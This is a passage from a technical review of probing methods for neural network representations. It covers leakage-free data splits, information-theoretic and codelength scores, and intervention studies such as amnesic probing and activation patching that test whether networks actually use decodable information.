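The same design would work for object classes. Suppose a decoder trained on cows in pastures fails on cows at the beach. Training a new decoder on beach photographs, and testing it on other cows at the beach, would show whether the class can still be decoded there. Training one decoder on both settings would show whether a single readout works for both. If it does, that would be better evidence that the network represents cows the same way regardless of background.

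### Better splits and what they cost

The main remedy for leakage is a grouped split, which puts all images of one object, patient or recording session in either the training set or the test set. If a dataset doesn't label these groups, software can find near-copies. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of data-centre hardware, gives each image a 64-bit code that changes little when the image changes slightly. It groups images whose codes differ from a central image's code by at most 6 bits. The leakage rate, the share of test images with a group member in the training set, was 75% for a random split and zero for the grouped one.

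Searching for near-duplicates can miss images that share a source but look different. In the cervical-cell collection with the smaller effect, merging parent images linked by near-duplicates changed accuracy by only 0.03 points compared with splitting by parent alone. The leakage came from shared parent images rather than stray copies, so recording each image's source is safer than searching for copies afterwards.

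Grouped splits make scores less precise because they leave fewer independent test cases. In *Refnd*, the standard deviation of the linear model's score over ten splits was 0.018 for random splits and 0.039 for the strictest ones. The Toybox test with new objects has roughly 8,400 frames but only 36 objects. If the decoder classified either all or none of each object's frames correctly, an accuracy of 50% would have a standard error of about 8 points. Treating the frames as independent would give a standard error of 0.5 points, which is far too small.

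Nested cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. An outer loop holds out one group of objects at a time for the final score. For each held-out group, an inner loop splits the remaining objects to choose the layer, penalty or stopping epoch. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) uses this approach to decode whether a video model has seen enough to answer a question. It chooses the layer and penalty in the inner loop and standardizes the features using only the training data, so the test groups influence neither step.

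This procedure requires more computation. With five outer groups, five inner groups and 30 settings, a researcher has to fit 750 decoders to choose the settings and five more for the final scores. At the speed Lehmann and colleagues achieved with L-BFGS, this would take about 13 minutes. The result is an average over five decoders that may use different settings, so it measures the whole procedure rather than one particular decoder.

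Repeating a test with new random seeds does not show how much the result depends on the split. *Temporal Pseudo-RGB Encoding for Label-Free Detection of VEEV Infection* (2026) trained classifiers to detect a virus in images of human cells and held out three different sets of cell cultures in turn. The main classifier's accuracy was 87.7%, 93.9% and 93.3% on the three sets, but the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.35 percentage points, so an interval based only on seeds would have been far too narrow.

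Differences between classifiers varied less. The main classifier, which used several frames, beat a single-frame version by 2.9, 5.0 and 4.9 points on the three test sets. The average lead was 4.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 7.2 if the three results are treated as independent. The true uncertainty may be greater because the training sets overlap. Johny and Sankoorikal corrected for such overlap in their seizure study.

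## Scores that count the effort of learning the classes

A decoder can reach the same held-out accuracy on two networks even if it needs 50 labelled images per class for one and 5,000 for the other. Several scores measure this effort as well as the final accuracy. In the experiments below, these scores distinguished real labels from random ones where accuracy did not, but they still depend on how the researcher trains the decoder.

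### The best decoder or a constrained one

Researchers disagree about which decoder to trust. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* recommends the most accurate one, however complex. Other researchers prefer a linear or otherwise constrained decoder because they want to know how easily a simple classifier could decode the classes.

The case for the most accurate decoder rests on the equation that Zhu and Rudzicz use to divide the loss into three terms. To derive it, let p be the true probability of an image's label given its features, and q the probability that the decoder gives to that label. The decoder's loss on the image is

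−log q = −log p + log(p/q).

Averaged over all images, −log p is H(T | R), the uncertainty about the labels that remains once the features are known, which equals H(T) − I(T; R). The average of log(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p‖q).

The divergence is never negative, so H(T) minus the expected loss can't exceed the true information. A better decoder brings this estimate closer to the true value.

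Stopping the decoder's training too soon increases the divergence. Suppose two classes are equally common and the features indicate the right one 90% of the time. The table gives the loss in bits.

| Decoder | Probability it gives to the indicated class | Accuracy | Loss | Estimated information | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped too soon | 0.6 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Ideal | 0.9 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |
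| Overconfident | 0.999 | 90% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

All three decoders make the same predictions, but a researcher who used the one whose training stopped too soon would find less than half of the information. Training too long can make the estimate even worse if the decoder becomes overconfident.

This error isn't negligible even with the best available decoder. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* trained 50 decoders for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. It compared BERT, whose features depend on the whole sentence, with fastText, which gives each word the same features in every sentence. In theory, BERT's features hold at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's, but the estimates were lower for BERT in six of eleven languages, by up to 0.13 bits. The paper attributes these impossible results to decoders that had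 too little data to approach the ideal decoder.

No layer can hold more class information than the pixels, so even a perfect decoder's score couldn't show that the network had made the classes easier to decode. The paper accepts that the same is true for language. It also notes that counting a decoder's layers is not enough to measure how easily information can be decoded, because even a decoder with one hidden layer can represent almost any function if that layer is wide enough.

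*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) recommends comparing decoders of increasing capacity instead of relying on one type. The comparison shows whether a linear decoder misses information that a more flexible one finds, as long as both have trained for long enough.

### Information that a linear decoder can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of allowed decoders, such as all linear ones. The usable information is

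I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R),

where H_V(T | R) is the lowest expected loss that any decoder in the family can reach with the features, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without them. The family must include decoders that ignore the features, which a linear decoder does when all its weights in W are zero. If the family contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information.

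Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which holds the same information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Similarly, in the earlier example, with one class near −1 or +1 (equally often) and the other near 0, the number determines the class, but the best linear decoder ignores it, so the usable information is zero. After the two ReLU filters, a linear decoder can obtain almost the full bit.

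For linear decoders, the divergence is therefore the information that no linear decoder can use plus the gap between the trained decoder and the best linear one.

Xu and colleagues also prove that usable information can be estimated from a sample, with an error that typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples. They assume that the researcher has found the decoder with the lowest loss on the sample, and that the logarithms of its probabilities stay within fixed limits. A low cap on epochs violates the first assumption. Endless training without a penalty on the weights violates the second if the classes are separable, because the weights then keep growing.

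*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies usable information to comparisons between networks. However, neither mutual information nor usable information accounts for how many labelled images a decoder needs to find its weights.

### Codelength

Codelength includes that cost. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the features. Voita and Titov calculate it with an online code, which they describe as a message from Alice to Bob:

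1. Alice and Bob both have the features, but only Alice has the labels. They agree on the decoder's architecture, starting weights and training procedure, and divide the examples into blocks.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block without a decoder. With K classes, each label costs log₂ K bits.
3. Both train a decoder on that block. They follow the same procedure, so they get the same weights and Alice doesn't have to send them.
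4. Alice encodes the next block using the decoder's probabilities. A label costs 1 bit if the decoder gave it a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if the probability was 1/8.
5. Both train a new decoder on all the labels sent so far, and repeat the process until Bob has every label.

The decoders' losses are enough to calculate the total, so nobody sends an actual message. In an example with invented losses, 80 images fall into four classes, so each label takes 2 bits to encode without a decoder.

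| Images in the block | Images the decoder has trained on | Bits per label, network A | Bits per label, network B | Total bits, A | Total bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 10 | 18 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 10 | 24 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8 | 8 |
| All 80 | | | | 48 | 70 |

With 40 training images, the decoders do equally well on both networks. Network A has the shorter code because its decoder needed fewer images to learn the classes. Each label is scored before the decoder trains on it, so memorizing earlier labels helps only if later blocks contain the same objects or near-copies of earlier images.

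The effort of learning the decoder is the codelength minus the total loss of a final decoder trained on all the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as the area under the learning curve and above the final loss. In the example, if each network's final decoder has a loss of 0.1 bits per label, or 8 bits over all the labels, the effort is 40 bits for A and 62 bits for B.

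Alice could instead send the decoder's weights directly, but then the result would depend on how she encoded them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the same model can have a short description under one code and a very long one under another. Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which uses less precision for weights that matter less, and got similar results to the online code on their language tasks. On images, however, *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) notes from earlier work that variational codes have often been much longer than online ones.

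### What codelength shows that accuracy misses

Voita and Titov applied Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and random-label control to three layers of ELMo. Layer 0 contains word features that ignore context. The decoder was nonlinear, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online codelength, real tags | Online codelength, random tags |
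|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

In layer 1, accuracy differed by only 5.6 points between the real and the random tags, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits to encode. Over about 950,000 training words, the real tags took 0.10 bits each and the random tags 0.54. In layer 0, the decoder was more accurate on the random tags, yet they took many more bits to encode than the real ones. A decoder can memorize a tag for nearly every word, but only after it has seen most of the words.

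Codelength also separated layers 1 and 2 more clearly than accuracy did. Layer 1 had the higher accuracy with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%), and layer 2 had it with another (97.48% against 97.38%). Their codelengths stayed well apart across five seeds.

The difference between trained and untrained networks was also larger in codelength than in accuracy. In a second experiment, on a larger collection of text, layer 1 of trained ELMo gave an accuracy of 97.8% and a codelength of 192 kilobits, compared with 95.7% and 294 kilobits when the weights above the word features were random. The variational and online codes sometimes ranked trained and random layers differently. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random version of layer 2 than for the trained one (54.3 versus 56.8 kilobits), but the online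 code was shorter for the trained version (55 versus 65 kilobits).

### Fixing a target loss

Codelength depends on the size of the dataset, and so can the ranking of networks. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, propose setting a target loss ε and measuring what a decoder needs to reach it. Let L(n) be the expected loss on new examples of a decoder trained on n examples. They define two measures:

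- **Sample complexity:** the smallest n for which L(n) is at most ε.
- **Surplus description length:** the sum of L(n) − ε over all n for which L(n) is above ε. This is the extra codelength compared with having a decoder of loss ε from the start.

They tested both on MNIST digits with three kinds of features: the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, the raw pixels, and the eight-number summary from a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits (a variational autoencoder, or VAE). The target was 0.1, and the losses and lengths below are in nats, units based on the natural logarithm.

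| Score | CIFAR-10 network | Pixels | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with 60 examples | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Codelength with 60 examples | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| Loss with 31,936 examples | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Codelength with 31,936 examples | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Examples needed to reach the target | 3,395 | 31,936 | More than 31,936 |
| Surplus description length | 261 | 1,837 | More than 1,705 |

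With 60 examples, the VAE features look best by both loss and codelength. With 31,936 examples, the CIFAR-10 network is by far the best, and the VAE has the highest loss. The target-based measures avoid ranking the features too early, because with 60 examples they show only that none of the features has reached the target.

The sample sizes in the table are approximate. Whitney and colleagues trained decoders at 20 dataset sizes, each about 1.57 times the one before, and reported the smallest size that met the target. A decoder trained on the pixels may therefore need between about 20,400 and 31,936 examples.

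If ε is lower than the uncertainty that remains even with the full image, no decoder can reach it. For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as the target. In practical work, the target can come from the application, such as 80% accuracy for a detector.

### A target on new data and a threshold on training data

Whitney and colleagues' target, like the threshold in the CORnet-S recipe, is a value that the loss has to reach, but it applies to the loss on new examples instead of training images.

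The difference is clearest with random labels. A decoder with enough features can still meet a training threshold on them. But if every new image gets one of two labels at random, the expected loss on new images can't fall below ln 2, or about 0.693, no matter how long the decoder trains or how large the dataset is. The decoder therefore correctly fails to reach a target of 0.1 on new data.

The training threshold ends one run on a fixed set of images, while the target on new data determines how many images the researcher needs. The decoder still needs a stopping rule at each dataset size, so a run that stops too soon can make the features appear to need more data. In the MNIST experiment, the loss for the pixels was 0.10 with 31,936 examples, right at the target. If incomplete training had raised the loss by 0.01, the result would have been "more than 31,936".

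### Do these scores remove the need to choose settings?

Voita and Titov say that codelength makes a manual search for decoder settings unnecessary. To support this, they repeated their experiment with ten decoders, which had one or two hidden layers and between 50 and 1,000 units per layer. For layer 0, eight of the ten decoders were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but codelength was shorter for the real tags with all ten. Codelength for the real tags was also shorter for layer 1 than for layer 2 with every decoder.

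The comparisons were robust, but the lengths themselves were less stable. For layer 1, they ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits on the real tags and from 477 to 790 kilobits on the random ones, so a researcher could report a random-to-real ratio anywhere from about 5 to 9.

All ten decoders used the same optimizer, learning rate and stopping rule, so the experiment shows that the conclusions hold across decoder sizes but doesn't test the effect of training. An online code trains a separate decoder for every block after the first, and the training of each one has to stop at some point. In the worked example, suppose a short epoch cap raised network A's code length to 1.9, 1.5 and 0.8 bits per label in the last three blocks. The total would rise from 48 bits to 101, and network A would look worse than B although its features had not changed.

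Small blocks are especially sensitive to the stopping rule. With 10 images, an epoch is a single batch, so a cap of 20 epochs allows only 20 training steps. A strict loss threshold can instead make training run too long, because so few images are nearly always separable and the decoder becomes overconfident. If it gives the true label a probability of 0.001, that label takes about 10 bits to encode, compared with 2 for guessing uniformly among four classes.

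Early stopping can also rely on labels that the codelength doesn't count. Voita and Titov monitor the loss on the development set during training. Bob would need that set's 40,117 labels to repeat the training, and sending them without a decoder would take about 220 kilobits, more than twice the 96 kilobits for layer 1. The extra bits are the same for every layer, so they don't directly favour any of them. But the first decoder trains on only about 950 words, while a set 42 times as large is used to help determine when its training stops.

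*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats the information a model absorbs as a property of the learning algorithm and the data, and distinguishes it from information in the representation. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that the cost of learning cannot be negative in the classical theory, which assumes an exact best fit, but that for trained networks this guarantee depends on a reasonable training procedure. If training of the final decoder in the example stopped too soon, leaving a loss of 0.4 bits per label instead of 0.1, network A's apparent cost of learning would fall from 40 bits to 16, even though the decoder was worse.

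Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on the decoder's training algorithm too. To limit this, they standardized all features and used the same number of training steps at every dataset size, so that small datasets didn't get less training. They also tried early stopping on the smaller datasets, which made no difference on MNIST.

Researchers can search for good settings when they measure codelength, and the search adds few bits. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) counts the optimizer and its settings as part of the model, whose description in principle adds to the codelength. If Alice and Bob agree on a list of 1,000 settings, Alice can name the best one in 10 bits. A researcher who keeps the default settings to avoid a search saves only a few bits and may report a code thousands of bits too long.

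### Codelengths for object classes

Image studies confirm that training affects codelength. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), an early application to MNIST and CIFAR, tried several models on each dataset and reported the best. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) then shortened the codes considerably in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*. They trained whole networks rather than decoders on frozen features, so the effects of training may be larger than for a linear decoder, whose loss is convex.

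On ImageNet, a random search over settings gave codelengths of 2.21 million nats for ResNet-50 and 1.97 million for the deeper ResNet-101. Tuning ResNet-50 by hand, with almost five times as much computation, reduced its codelength to 1.93 million. ResNet-101 was better after the random search, but extra tuning for ResNet-50 alone reversed the order.

On CIFAR-10, three changes together shortened the code for one network from 32,400 to 23,300 nats. Most of the reduction came from changing the network's layers. Adjusting the network's confidence to match its accuracy, which doesn't change its predictions, shortened the code by about 600 nats.

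Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, scored frozen image features by codelength and included the search for settings in the score. They trained many decoders in parallel, from linear ones to networks with seven hidden layers, each with every combination of settings in a grid. For each new image, they combined the decoders' predictions, giving more weight to decoders that had recently done well. A linear decoder could therefore get the most weight while there was little data, and a more complex one could get the most weight later.

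According to Li, Bornschein and Hutter's bound, switching between decoders adds little to the codelength, at most about 200 bits for 100 decoders and ten switches over 50,000 images. Their decoders also train continuously on new and earlier images, so there is no stopping rule for each block. Instead, they have to choose how much to repeat training on earlier images, and they acknowledge that the exact codelength depends heavily on the training algorithm.

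The comparison covers six networks on 19 datasets, some for classifying objects and others for tasks such as counting objects and judging distance. The table shows each network's average rank, where 1 is best.

| Network and pretraining | Linear decoder's accuracy | Best accuracy with hidden layers | Codelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 2.26 | 1.84 | 1.89 |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 2.37 | 2.63 | 2.53 |
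| ViT-B/16, MAE | 3.84 | 3.24 | 3.79 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 4.18 | 4.21 | 4.16 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 4.53 | 4.63 | 4.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 3.82 | 4.45 | 4.42 |

The ResNet-50 trained with labels is third by linear accuracy but last by codelength. This is weak evidence that the scores disagree, because average ranks must differ by at least 1.89 to be statistically distinguishable, and those of the last four networks are much closer. The top two networks are the same under all three scores.

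On CIFAR-100, the decoder most often preferred had one hidden layer for 13 of the 14 networks and was linear for the other, which used DINO. Counting objects and judging their position or orientation often required three or more hidden layers. A linear decoder is therefore nearly sufficient for reading object classes from these networks, but it may still miss some usable information.

The same approach can compare decoding frozen features with training the whole network further. For a ResNet-50 pretrained with BYOL, further training on ImageNet helped only when there were more than about 800,000 labelled images.

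Learning curves are useful even when no codelength is calculated. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) froze models of the mouse visual cortex and trained linear decoders on samples of different sizes. The decoders identified orientation well above chance after training on very small samples, while their accuracy for direction of motion stayed close to chance. These properties are simpler than object classes, but the same design would show whether a decoder can learn to identify "dog" from a few examples or needs thousands.

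## Whether the network itself uses the classes a decoder finds

A decoder's held-out score cannot establish the last of the four claims, that the network uses the class, because a network can contain easily decoded class information that it does not use. The network can also use information that a linear decoder misses.

### Why readable and used information differ

A layer affects the output only through the weights of later layers. Suppose a layer has two features, h1 and h2, where h2 is +1 for every dog and −1 for every cat. A decoder can use h2 to separate dogs from cats perfectly, but if the next layer computes only 3 × h1, setting h2 to zero would not change the output. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) explains that linear decodability means a downstream neuron could extract the information if it received input from enough of the layer. Decodability alone does not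 show whether any neuron does so.

Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, found a large gap of this kind in LLaVA1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. When they asked it what each picture showed, its answer contained the correct class name for 22.8% of ImageNet pictures and 5.9% of flower pictures. Linear decoders on its last layer scored 77.1% and 96.2%.

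Part of the gap came from the form of the answers. When the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the listed class names, its best ImageNet score rose to 47.6%. The decoder had also trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, while the model had seen few examples of many of the classes. After further training on such examples, the model reached 85.7%. The class information was already present before this training, but the model had not learned to turn it into class names.

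Conversely, a network can classify objects very well at its output even when a linear decoder trained to convergence on an intermediate layer scores poorly. One reason is that later layers can separate classes that a linear decoder cannot. In the earlier ReLU example, a linear decoder fails before the filters, but the network can classify perfectly after them. Information can also be spread over many positions in an image, so a decoder at one position receives too little of it.

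### A simulated brain that recognized cats

Bae, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Lessons From Deep Neural Networks for Studying the Coding Principles*, treated an image classifier as a brain to compare a decoder's classifications with the network's own. Their network had six fully connected layers and learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with about 53% test accuracy. They used its last hidden layer, with 20 units, as the recorded brain region. They trained a linear support vector machine, a decoder that maximizes the margin, on this layer to separate 900 cat images from 900 images of the other nine classes. They then tested the decoder and the network on 100 other cat images, and later repeated the simulation with a stronger network.

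| Network | Network's own accuracy on cats | Decoder's accuracy on cats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28% | 82% | 54 points |
| ResNet-18 | 85% | 91% | 6 points |

Bae and colleagues attribute the overestimate to different chance levels, but these explain only part of it. The network chose among ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy, while the decoder chose between two, so guessing would give 50%. Even allowing for this difference, the network covered 20% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, while the decoder covered 64%.

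The mix of training images probably contributed too. Cats made up a tenth of the network's training images but half of the decoder's. If the network gives an image a 30% probability of being a cat and a 40% probability of being a dog, it answers "dog". Training a decoder on equal numbers of cats and other images multiplies the odds of "cat" by nine, from 3:7 to 27:7, so an ideal decoder with the same information would give "cat" a probability of 79%. The test also contained only cats, so a decoder that always answered "cat" would have scored 100%.

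The network's output layer is also a linear classifier on the same 20 units, but the decoder had an easier task. The gap therefore need not mean that the network did not use information about cats. A ten-way decoder, scored on images from every class, would allow a fairer comparison.

Another of their simulations shows that a network may use something other than the class the researcher has in mind. They added one veterinary hospital's logo to the cat pictures and a different one to the dog pictures. A network trained on these pictures relied mainly on the logos. It told cats from dogs with 78% accuracy, compared with 38% without the logos. A decoder for "cat" could succeed on such a network without using any information about the animal.

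### Decoder and network accuracy during training

*Two Speeds of Learning* makes a closer comparison, because the decoder and the network sort images into the same classes using the same features. At many points during training, the study freezes the last layer of features and trains a linear decoder on them, with the same split of training and test data as the network. The network's final layer is also linear, so if the decoder does better on test images, the network is making poor use of its features.

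The study examines grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but its test accuracy jumps only much later. It also examines epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as training continues.

In one grokking example, a network was trained on 1,000 MNIST digits with starting weights six times their usual size. Before test accuracy jumped, the gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for the decoder, which suggests the network's final layer had overfitted. Decoder accuracy was also falling, so the features themselves seemed to be getting worse. The study concludes that the late jump was an artefact of the unusual training. The delay disappeared with normal starting weights and 10,000 digits.

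The double descent example is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels. The decoder was more accurate than the network on both training and test images, measured against the correct labels. The decoder's test accuracy levelled off while the network's fell. Training without wrong labels removed both the double descent and these warning signs. However, if the decoder trained on corrected labels, part of its lead could come from better labels. The paper plots the accuracy gaps but does not state their sizes.

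The decoder was trained for only 200 full-batch epochs of AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, so each weight could move by only about 0.2. Such a short run is unlikely to explain why a decoder beats the network, but it could explain a fall in decoder accuracy if the features shrank as the network trained. The critical dimension, which the study uses to calculate manifold capacity, rose over the same period, so the classes had become harder to separate. Because the overall size of the features does not affect this measure, the rise makes a real decline in the MNIST features more likely.

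### Changing the features and measuring the effect

In an intervention, the experimenter changes the features inside the network, lets the later layers run as usual and measures how the output changes. One method removes the direction that a decoder found. If w is the decoder's list of weights, the new features are

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

For h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), w·h is 2 and w·w is 1, so h′ is (0.8, −0.6). Then w·h′ is zero, as it would be for any other image, so this decoder can no longer tell images apart. A second method, activation patching, replaces some of one image's features with those from another image.

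Any disturbance can harm a network, so both methods need a control disturbance of similar size. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) removed decoder directions from a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. The decoders had read information about the puzzles' constraints, but removing their directions changed the network's behaviour about as little as removing random directions.

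A decoder can also combine components that the network uses with others that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that removing components that mattered to both the decoder and the network changed the network's output far more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the decoder. Removing the decoder-only components changed the decoder's output but not the network's behaviour.

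### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied removal to BERT, a language model whose features have 768 dimensions. Removing one decoder's directions is rarely enough, because a new decoder can often find the same property in the directions that remain. They trained a decoder, removed its directions and trained another on what was left, repeating this until the latest decoder was at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. Decoders that fail because of poor training could trigger this stopping rule while the property is still readable.

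The table shows how well BERT predicted words after each removal. Its accuracy with intact features was about 94%.

| Property | Decoder accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
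| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The evidence that the network uses a class is clearest for part of speech, since removing that information did far more damage than removing the same number of random directions. The evidence is weaker for grammatical dependency. Removing it meant removing 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as harmful.

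A decoder could identify the ends of phrases with 83% accuracy, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties, decoder accuracy had almost no rank correlation with importance (0.085), although six cases are too few to estimate a correlation well. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which removing the information at the last layer cannot test.

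Whether a network uses a class also depends on the task. In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%, so BERT may use that information slightly in this case.

### Interventions on object classes

In *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*, Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021) tested whether recurrent networks use the information that decoders find in the networks' feedback signals. They trained five networks to recognize 20 categories of digits and clothing in cluttered images. Each network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and processed each image in four time steps. The networks' average accuracy was 81.2%.

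Linear decoders could read the object's category, location, orientation and size. The last three each had two possible values, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Average decoding accuracy for these three rose from 65.2% at the first step to 84.9% at the fourth.

To test whether the networks used this information, the researchers ran a second copy of the network on the same image with one property changed, such as an object moved from top to bottom. They fed the second copy's recurrent signal into the first. As a control, they applied a change of the same size in a random direction. Their measure of importance is

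(accuracy with the control − accuracy with the changed property) / original accuracy.

With invented accuracies of 72%, 60% and 80%, importance would be 0.15.

Category, location, orientation and size all mattered in the recurrent signals to the convolutional layers. Decoders could also read category from the signal that the fully connected layer sent back to itself, but neither category nor the other properties mattered there. Removing that connection did not reduce accuracy. This is good evidence that the trained networks didn't need the category information in that connection, though other connections may have carried the same information.

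Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects and found mismatches in both directions between what decoders could read from its features and what the network used. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and also has a summary token, which collects information for the final answer. Their network had 12 layers and counted one to ten black shapes with 100% accuracy. They trained linear decoders to read the count from individual patches or from the summary token, then swapped features between images with different counts.

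In the middle layers, decoders were poor at reading the number of objects from patches that contained an object. Yet when the researchers took such a patch from an image with two objects and put it into an image with one, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2. In the final layers, decoders on these patches were over 90% accurate, but swapping the patches had no effect. Decoders on the summary token were also over 90% accurate by the middle layers, but swapping the token changed the answer only in the final layers.

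The general pattern held in 20 pairs of images. The poor decoding in the middle layers is less certain than the effects of swapping, because the dataset had only about 750 training images for 768 features per patch. The middle patches seem to hold only a rough count, since swapping a patch from an image with three objects into an image with one raised the answer to 2 but never to 3.

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared decoding ImageNet classes from groups of units with removing those groups, in AlexNet and three other networks. They divided each layer's units into 16 groups by how strongly the units preferred a class and how active they were overall. They trained a decoder on each group, then set the group's units to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

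Units that responded unusually strongly or weakly to a class gave the best decoding, but removal did the most damage when units both preferred the class and were highly active. In one AlexNet layer, removing such a group lowered "bookcase" by almost 300 places, while "junco", a bird, never fell by more than 60 in any layer. The mismatch between decoding and removal may partly reflect the method, because setting an almost inactive unit to zero changes little, even though the network could still use that inactivity as evidence.

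Here too, an average over classes can hide large effects on individual classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing the five most informative units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28%.

### When removal gives the wrong answer

Removing a decoder's direction can damage other information. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even if one set of features separates the classes perfectly. A maximum-margin decoder will also use other features if they help with the examples closest to the boundary.

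Suppose a network labels scenes as indoor or outdoor using only a background feature, and a separate feature distinguishes cats from dogs. The linear decoder that separates cats from dogs with the widest margin gives both features equal weight. The table shows the effect of removing that decoder's direction.

| Image | Animal feature before | Background feature before | Animal feature after | Background feature after |
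|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog outdoors | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat outdoors | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Dog indoors | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The network can no longer classify the first two scenes, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had used the animal's class. The animal feature still separates the cat from the dog in the last two images. Kumar and colleagues show that further rounds of removal cannot undo the damage and may eventually destroy all the information in the features. They name amnesic probing as one of the methods affected.

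Removing a property from a network's features can also remove information correlated with it. Removing random directions is a weak control for this, because random directions don't target correlated features. Elazar and colleagues used a better control, in which they gave BERT the true labels of the removed property and retrained its word-prediction layer. Word-prediction accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical dependency, so removing dependency had also removed other information.

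Even a converged decoder's weights do not necessarily show which features carry the class. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) describes Haufe and colleagues' proof of this. If one feature is the class plus noise and another is the same noise alone, the best decoder subtracts the second from the first, so the second gets a large weight although it holds no class information by itself.

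Stopping the decoder too soon adds another error, because its direction can take a long time to settle. In the earlier two-feature example, x1 is large and barely separates the classes, while x2 is small and separates them almost perfectly. Suppose a network uses only x1, for instance to judge brightness. Removing the direction the decoder has learned after one epoch would erase 99% of x1 and disrupt the network, making it seem to depend on the class. Removing the direction learned after 40 epochs would erase 7% of x1, and removing the converged direction would erase almost none.

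Undertraining can also hide the network's use of a class. A decoder that starts from random weights and barely trains still points largely in its random starting direction. Removing that direction may affect the network no more than removing a random direction, the control, even if the network depends on the class. Repeating the removal with decoders trained for longer and from several starting points would reveal both errors.

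Swapping features between images avoids these errors because it doesn't rely on a decoder's direction, but it transfers everything that differs between the two images. Thorat and colleagues could limit this by generating pairs of images that differed in a single property, which is much harder with ordinary photographs.
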